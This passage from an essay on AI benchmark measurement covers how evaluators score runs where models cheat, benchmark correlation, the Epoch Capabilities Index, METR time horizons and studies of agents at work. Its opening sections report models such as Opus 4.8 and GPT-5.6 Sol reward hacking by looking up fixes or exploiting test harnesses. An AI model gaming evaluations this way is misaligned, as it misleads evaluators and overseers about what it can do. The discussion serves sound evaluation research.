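Evaluators who find cheating in a transcript still have to decide how to score it. Opus 4.8's score of 87.1% counts every pass, including those in which the model retrieved the fix. Counting those as failures would leave only 37% of the passes and lower the score to about 32%. The model scored 73.0% in the sealed environment, so it could evidently solve most of the tasks whose answers it had looked up. The sealed score is the best estimate of its coding ability, though it may be a little low if sealing the environment also blocked legitimate help, such as online documentation.

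METR found an even larger effect when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness.

| How METR treats detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |

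Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Its standard rule gives a model no credit for cheating that evaluators detect, but this can understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating.

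After an improved detector flagged more unintended solutions on the search test BrowseComp, Anthropic corrected two scores in its report on Claude Opus 4.6, using a different rule for each. For a single agent, it marked three of these solutions as wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a team of agents, it blocked the leaks and reran 11 questions. Eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24.

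Terminal-Bench now requires leaderboard submissions to include the transcript of every passing attempt. An AI judge reads the transcripts, and attempts that involve reward hacking score zero, though developers can challenge the verdicts. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, publishes audit data that list each deliberate exploit attempt and the reward it received, along with 11 borderline cases it did not count. Readers can use the data to recalculate the scores under a different rule.

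### Gaming or an honest choice?

Many choices that change a score are legitimate. Artificial Analysis originally rejected multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". When it began to accept them, one Llama 4 model rose from 36 to 43 on its index and another from 49 to 50. The change corrected a grading error and was justified regardless of which models gained. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. The choice between harnesses was also open, since ARC Prize published both.

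A developer that reports only the setting with the higher score is harder to judge. The choice is easier to defend if the developer made it before seeing any scores, gives competing models equally favourable settings, and sells the product with the same settings. A dated plan and a list of every run would be evidence of this. If the advantage disappears on fresh tasks, the developer probably selected a lucky result, though perhaps without meaning to mislead.

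Concealment is stronger evidence of intent than rule-breaking alone. Terminal-Bench reports that the makers of one agent, OB-1, changed the time limits in an early submission but claimed not to know that this broke the rules. The makers of another agent, Pilot, said they had uploaded the benchmark's tests with it by accident. Either explanation could be true. But OB-1 also contained encrypted solutions, which are hard to explain as a mistake. Terminal-Bench removed it from the leaderboard, and its makers apologised publicly.

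Whether a model is reward hacking also depends on its instructions. If a project's maintainers have already fixed a bug, a programmer should normally use their fix, and a user may want an agent to do the same. Using that fix is reward hacking when the task calls for an original solution. As evidence of reward hacking, the *OWE-Bench* auditors therefore require commands that show the agent's purpose, such as editing the program that collects the results. They allow the use of public methods and code. They don't require the model to admit its purpose in its reasoning, because some models reveal far more of their reasoning than others.

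Outsiders can use transcripts of this kind to check a model's conduct, but there is usually no equivalent record of the developer's conduct. They can't tell from a published score whether a company tested one version or 20, unless the company discloses the runs it discarded.

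## How far scores agree with each other and with results at work

A benchmark score is useful beyond that benchmark only if it helps predict something else, such as a score on another test or results at work. Scores on different benchmarks agree well when the models differ greatly in strength, but much less well among the year's best models. The link between scores and results at work is weaker still, though part of the apparent gap comes from comparing different units.

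### One factor behind many scores

To find out how far benchmarks agree, an analyst makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and puts the columns on a common scale. Principal component analysis, a standard method, then finds the weighted sum of the columns that preserves as much of the variation between models as possible. That sum is the common factor. If there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the factor accounts for this share of the variation:

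(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The share of variation that one factor explains depends heavily on which models are in the table. Suppose ten tests all measure the same ability, each with an independent error of about 5 points. If the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation between any two tests is 20² / (20² + 5²) ≈ 0.94, and one factor explains 95% of the variation. If the table contains only leading models, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation drops to 0.5 and the share to 55%, although the tests haven't changed. A high share in a table that runs from GPT-3 to GPT-6 is therefore weak evidence that one number separates this year's models well.

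Few models have taken all the same tests, so a plain weighted sum is often impossible. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI maintains, gets around this by estimating the models and the tests together:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope, a, sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A program fits these values to the known results of about 200 models on about 50 benchmarks. A model tested on only a few benchmarks can still be placed on the scale, because other models' results link those benchmarks to the rest. The numbering is a convention, which currently puts GPT-5 at 150.

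Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reports that Claude Fable 5 had an ECI of 161, two points above GPT-5.5 Pro, and led it on SWE-Bench Pro by 80.3% to 58.6%. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the same public tasks in 2025. The ECI formula fits the results for GPT-5 and Fable 5 with a difficulty of 152.1 and a slope of 0.158. But with those values it predicts about 75% for GPT-5.5 Pro, 16 points more than the model scored.

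Part of that miss may come from the test itself. The scores came from different harnesses, and when Luo and colleagues audited passing attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, they found reward hacking on 73% of the tasks they compared for Fable 5. A lead that comes from copying fixes wouldn't show up on other tests, so a general index shouldn't reflect it.

### When the leaders change places

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were the leading models of September 2026, and which one ranked first depended on the benchmark or leaderboard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. According to the software company Improvado, Astra scored higher on the hardest maths tests and Epoch's index, while Fable 5.1 led on an Arena leaderboard for agents by less than the margin of error.

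The evidence on software was mixed but somewhat favored Anthropic. Astra scored below even the older Fable 5 on MirrorCode, a coding benchmark that Epoch AI runs. However, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra tied with Fable 5.1 on its coding index and cost about 40% less per task.

A combined index can't settle such a dispute, because someone has to choose its contents. Version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scored Fable 5.1 at 66 and GPT-6 Astra at 61. By 9 September, a revision of the index had removed that lead, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* shows both models at 53. At the end of the month, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Google's new model at 53 too, and GPT-6.1 Sol at 52. In November, the newer models Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch's index.

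Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that evaluators should measure this unevenness directly. They call models "jagged" because the same model can match experts on hard tasks and fail at tasks most people find simple. They propose publishing a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses, which would be more useful than a single score to a buyer who needs only mathematics or only software.

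### Do the games predict the work?

Several models have scores on both the ARC-AGI-3 games and tests of paid work, which allows a rough check on whether skill-acquisition scores predict task completion. The Intelligence Index suits the comparison because none of its ten tests is a game with unstated rules. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* lists the tests, which include a version of GDPval, long office assignments, business workflows (AutomationBench-AA), command-line work and academic questions. GDPx is SemiAnalysis's set of tasks from high-value fields.

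| Model | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Intelligence Index | AutomationBench-AA | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 30 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – | 60% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 53 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 53 | 69% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | – | – | 19.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – | – | 16.4% |

When a company replaced Sol with Astra, a much better model, both kinds of score rose, but by very different amounts. Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on the games, but only nine points higher on business workflows, where it beat xAI's Grok 4.6 by only two points. Artificial Analysis rated Astra about 90 Elo points above Sol on long office assignments, so Astra should win about 63% of direct comparisons. Astra's analysis was better than Sol's, but its presentation was worse.

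Two scores rising together over time is weak evidence that they are connected. Shoe sizes and reading scores also rise together as children get older. Comparing models of about the same age is a better test, and the table shows no connection among them. Argon and Astra differ by 13 points on the games but have the same score on the index. Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on the games and lower on GDPx, though the GDPx gap could easily be due to chance.

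Two comparisons are also too few to rule out a connection. Even with five models, a correlation would have to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The choice of harness adds to the problem, because the Standard scores partly reflect note-taking and the Provider Adapter scores are too close to 100% to separate the leading models. The results do show that a large gain on the games can come without a comparable gain at work.

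*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes trials that suggest why. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. As far as he could tell, no public instructions existed. The model read the code of two programs that control the device, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six games that worked the first time. This is close to what ARC-AGI-3 tests.

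Mollick also asked the model to recreate a famously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The research was accurate, and Mollick thinks it would have taken people months, but the first version was a joyless 15-week course with tests. The second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick complained, but it identified none of them itself. It had no signal that the website was dull, like the one a player gets on completing a game level. These are one person's impressions of a few projects, and Mollick wonders whether he had failed to specify what he wanted.

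### Order without distance

Benchmarks can put models in the right order without measuring how far apart they are. A rise from 20% to 30% on a test may take a smaller or larger advance than a rise from 80% to 90%. The ECI has the same problem because its distances depend on the S-shaped curve in its formula. With this curve, a rise from 27% to 50% counts the same as a rise from 50% to 73% on every test. A somewhat different curve could fit the results about as well and keep nearly the same ranking, but it would widen some gaps between models and narrow others.

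Time horizons are measured in hours, a real unit, but an extra hour may not always represent the same gain in ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.9 hours by METR's later estimate, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12. If hours measured ability directly, that 7.1-hour increase would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which few people would accept. On a logarithmic scale, the same increase is a little over one doubling, compared with more than six doublings between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Progress looks steady or explosive depending on the scale, and the data don't determine which scale is right.

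In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus points out that Claude Mythos was not far off the existing trend on the ECI, although METR's graph had caused alarm. He also attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters rather than to larger models. The two measures probably differ partly because METR tests mostly software, where Mythos was especially strong, and partly because METR's graph can show task lengths in hours on a linear scale, while the ECI works more like a logarithm of those hours.

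Agreement between the two measures is also weaker confirmation than it looks. Both show progress speeding up in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. But at the time, designers were introducing many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, at which those models excel. If the mix of tests shifted towards the models' strengths, that shift alone could explain the faster progress on both measures.

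A defender of time horizons can reply that they don't need to measure ability. A manager may want to know, in hours, how long a task an agent can take on, and the forecast that this length doubles every 131 days can be tested without defining "ability". An Elo gap similarly translates into a share of wins. I don't think either claim needs a scale of ability.

 

That defence works only if the tasks people want done resemble those in the test. It also doesn't support statements such as "twice as capable", because the score has no agreed zero or unit.

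### Timing developers with and without AI

METR tested the connection with work directly in a randomised trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Before the trial, they expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

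The result seemed to clash with benchmark scores, so METR (2025) gave 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects to an AI agent working alone. The tasks had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the original contributors' tests on 38% of them, but reviewers found none of the work they inspected ready to merge. The problems included missing tests, poor formatting and weak code, and METR's later study of maintainers found much the same. A model can therefore score reasonably well on a benchmark and still produce work that an expert would take longer to fix than to redo from scratch.

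METR then repeated the trial with newer models and ran into a selection problem. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it unaided. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and add 10% to the other six. AI would save 14% of the total time, but if the developer withheld those four tasks, the trial would record a 10% slowdown.

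Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If someone supervises three agents for two hours and finishes three tasks, recording two hours for each task gives a total of six hours, though the person worked only two. METR concluded that newer models speed developers up materially, probably by more than the raw data suggest, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure the effect reliably. The 19% slowdown is good evidence about early 2025 but not about late 2026.

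### What agents finish inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe their own staff delegating work to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) is the most detailed account so far, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises its main results. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 23% without help in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

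Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so these percentages don't come from a fixed set. Researchers may have learned to hand over work that suits the agents, which would raise the success rate even if the models had stayed the same. But researchers who trust agents more may give them harder work, which would hide progress. The Rundown AI adds that OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. If the 35% counts only unaided successes among the same tasks, the success rate including tasks where humans intervened must be above 70%.

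Results also varied greatly by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). An average across both types of work would not accurately describe performance on either.

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. In October the median researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day at list prices, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. That preference may not reflect a real benefit, since the developers in METR's study thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down. Interviewees complained about the agents' research judgement and about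 "AI slop". The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but researchers also had more computing power, so agents may not be the reason.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the work are becoming automated with people still involved. By contrast, The Rundown AI reports that in November METR estimated Anthropic's progress on well-defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged AI assistance likely to explain most of the increase. METR had no controlled comparison, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

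Both findings can be true. Anthropic may be ahead of Google in using agents, or progress on benchmarks may have sped up without a similar change in research as a whole. Using benchmark progress to measure AI's effect on research also assumes that benchmark scores track the results that matter, which is the original question.

### Naam's comparison of hours

Ramez Naam used the internal data from OpenAI and Google to challenge extrapolations of METR's graph. He compared internal and benchmark 80% time horizons. METR's suite can't measure the newest models reliably, so the benchmark figures are METR-style horizons estimated from each model's ECI. For matched models, the estimated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

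His larger ratios compare the internal figures with the estimated best horizon on 1 September, 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons were about 12 and 9 minutes. The matched ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer, because comparing internal results with a stronger model widens the gap.

Even those may compare hours measured in different ways. METR times people who are new to a project, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to make the same repairs. If OpenAI's figures refer to its own researchers, who know the code, an hour at OpenAI could correspond to 5 to 18 hours on METR's scale, and the ratio of 33 would shrink to between about 2 and 7. This correction is rough because METR's figure comes from a small experiment on its own code, but it is large enough to change the conclusion.

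The choice of 80% also matters. METR's formula can be applied roughly to OpenAI's two sets of success rates, if the midpoints of the brackets are taken to be 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
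| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon barely grew, in line with Naam's claim that OpenAI's internal horizon is falling further behind the extrapolations. But the implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's 131 days. Agents got much better at long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones. Each curve has only two points, the 80% figures are extrapolated far below the shortest task in the data, and changes in the mix of tasks could explain part of the growth at 50%. The internal data don't clearly contradict METR's trend, and they conflict most with the assumption that reliability improves at the same pace.

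Naam lists three objections from critics, including that the ECI may be a poor basis for estimating horizons. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best models do at work. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic is ahead because it hasn't published comparable figures, and Naam criticises it for this.

The third objection, that some internal tasks are impossible, could explain a lot. A researcher may ask an agent to make an idea work when the idea is wrong. If 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6 in METR's formula, that alone makes the 80% horizon about a fifth as long. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, while a company's records include whatever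 its staff tried.

### Why a high score may not speed up work

Epoch AI asks why people still write their own emails if models can do most hour-long tasks in METR's suite. It thinks the main reason is probably the limited range of those tasks, since a time horizon measured on software may not apply to other work. Even within AI research, results depend on the kind of task. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from August 2026, describes a test in which agents worked on the main questions of two unpublished papers, with thousands of dollars for computing and model use. The agents had to choose promising hypotheses and abandon poor ones without a program to check their progress. The sample is small, but the agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers were unpublished.

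Missing context also makes ordinary tasks harder. A benchmark prompt usually includes what the solver needs, while an employee relies on knowledge picked up on the job, such as which client dislikes phone calls and why the team dropped last year's plan. When Epoch tested models on its own tasks, it gave them roughly the context a new employee would get, and none met its standard for staff. Better access to documents and past conversations should help, but only with knowledge that somebody has written down.

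Low reliability does more harm at work than on a benchmark because tasks at work depend on each other. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each of ten steps would complete all ten only 11% of the time if nobody corrected its mistakes. On a benchmark that scored the steps separately, the same agent would average 80%.

Someone therefore has to check the work, which may take up much of the time saved. Agents at OpenAI run for 5.7 workdays, or about 46 hours, for each day a researcher works. If reviewing the output took a tenth as long as producing it, a researcher would spend more than half the day on review. Better models could shorten reviews by making fewer mistakes, or lengthen them by making mistakes that are harder to find.

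Slow adoption is a plausible explanation for the gap at companies that have hardly changed how they work, and Epoch AI accepts that underuse may account for some of the missing automation. But slow adoption can't explain much of the gap at OpenAI, where more than two thirds of researchers run at least four agents at once at their daily peak, on average.
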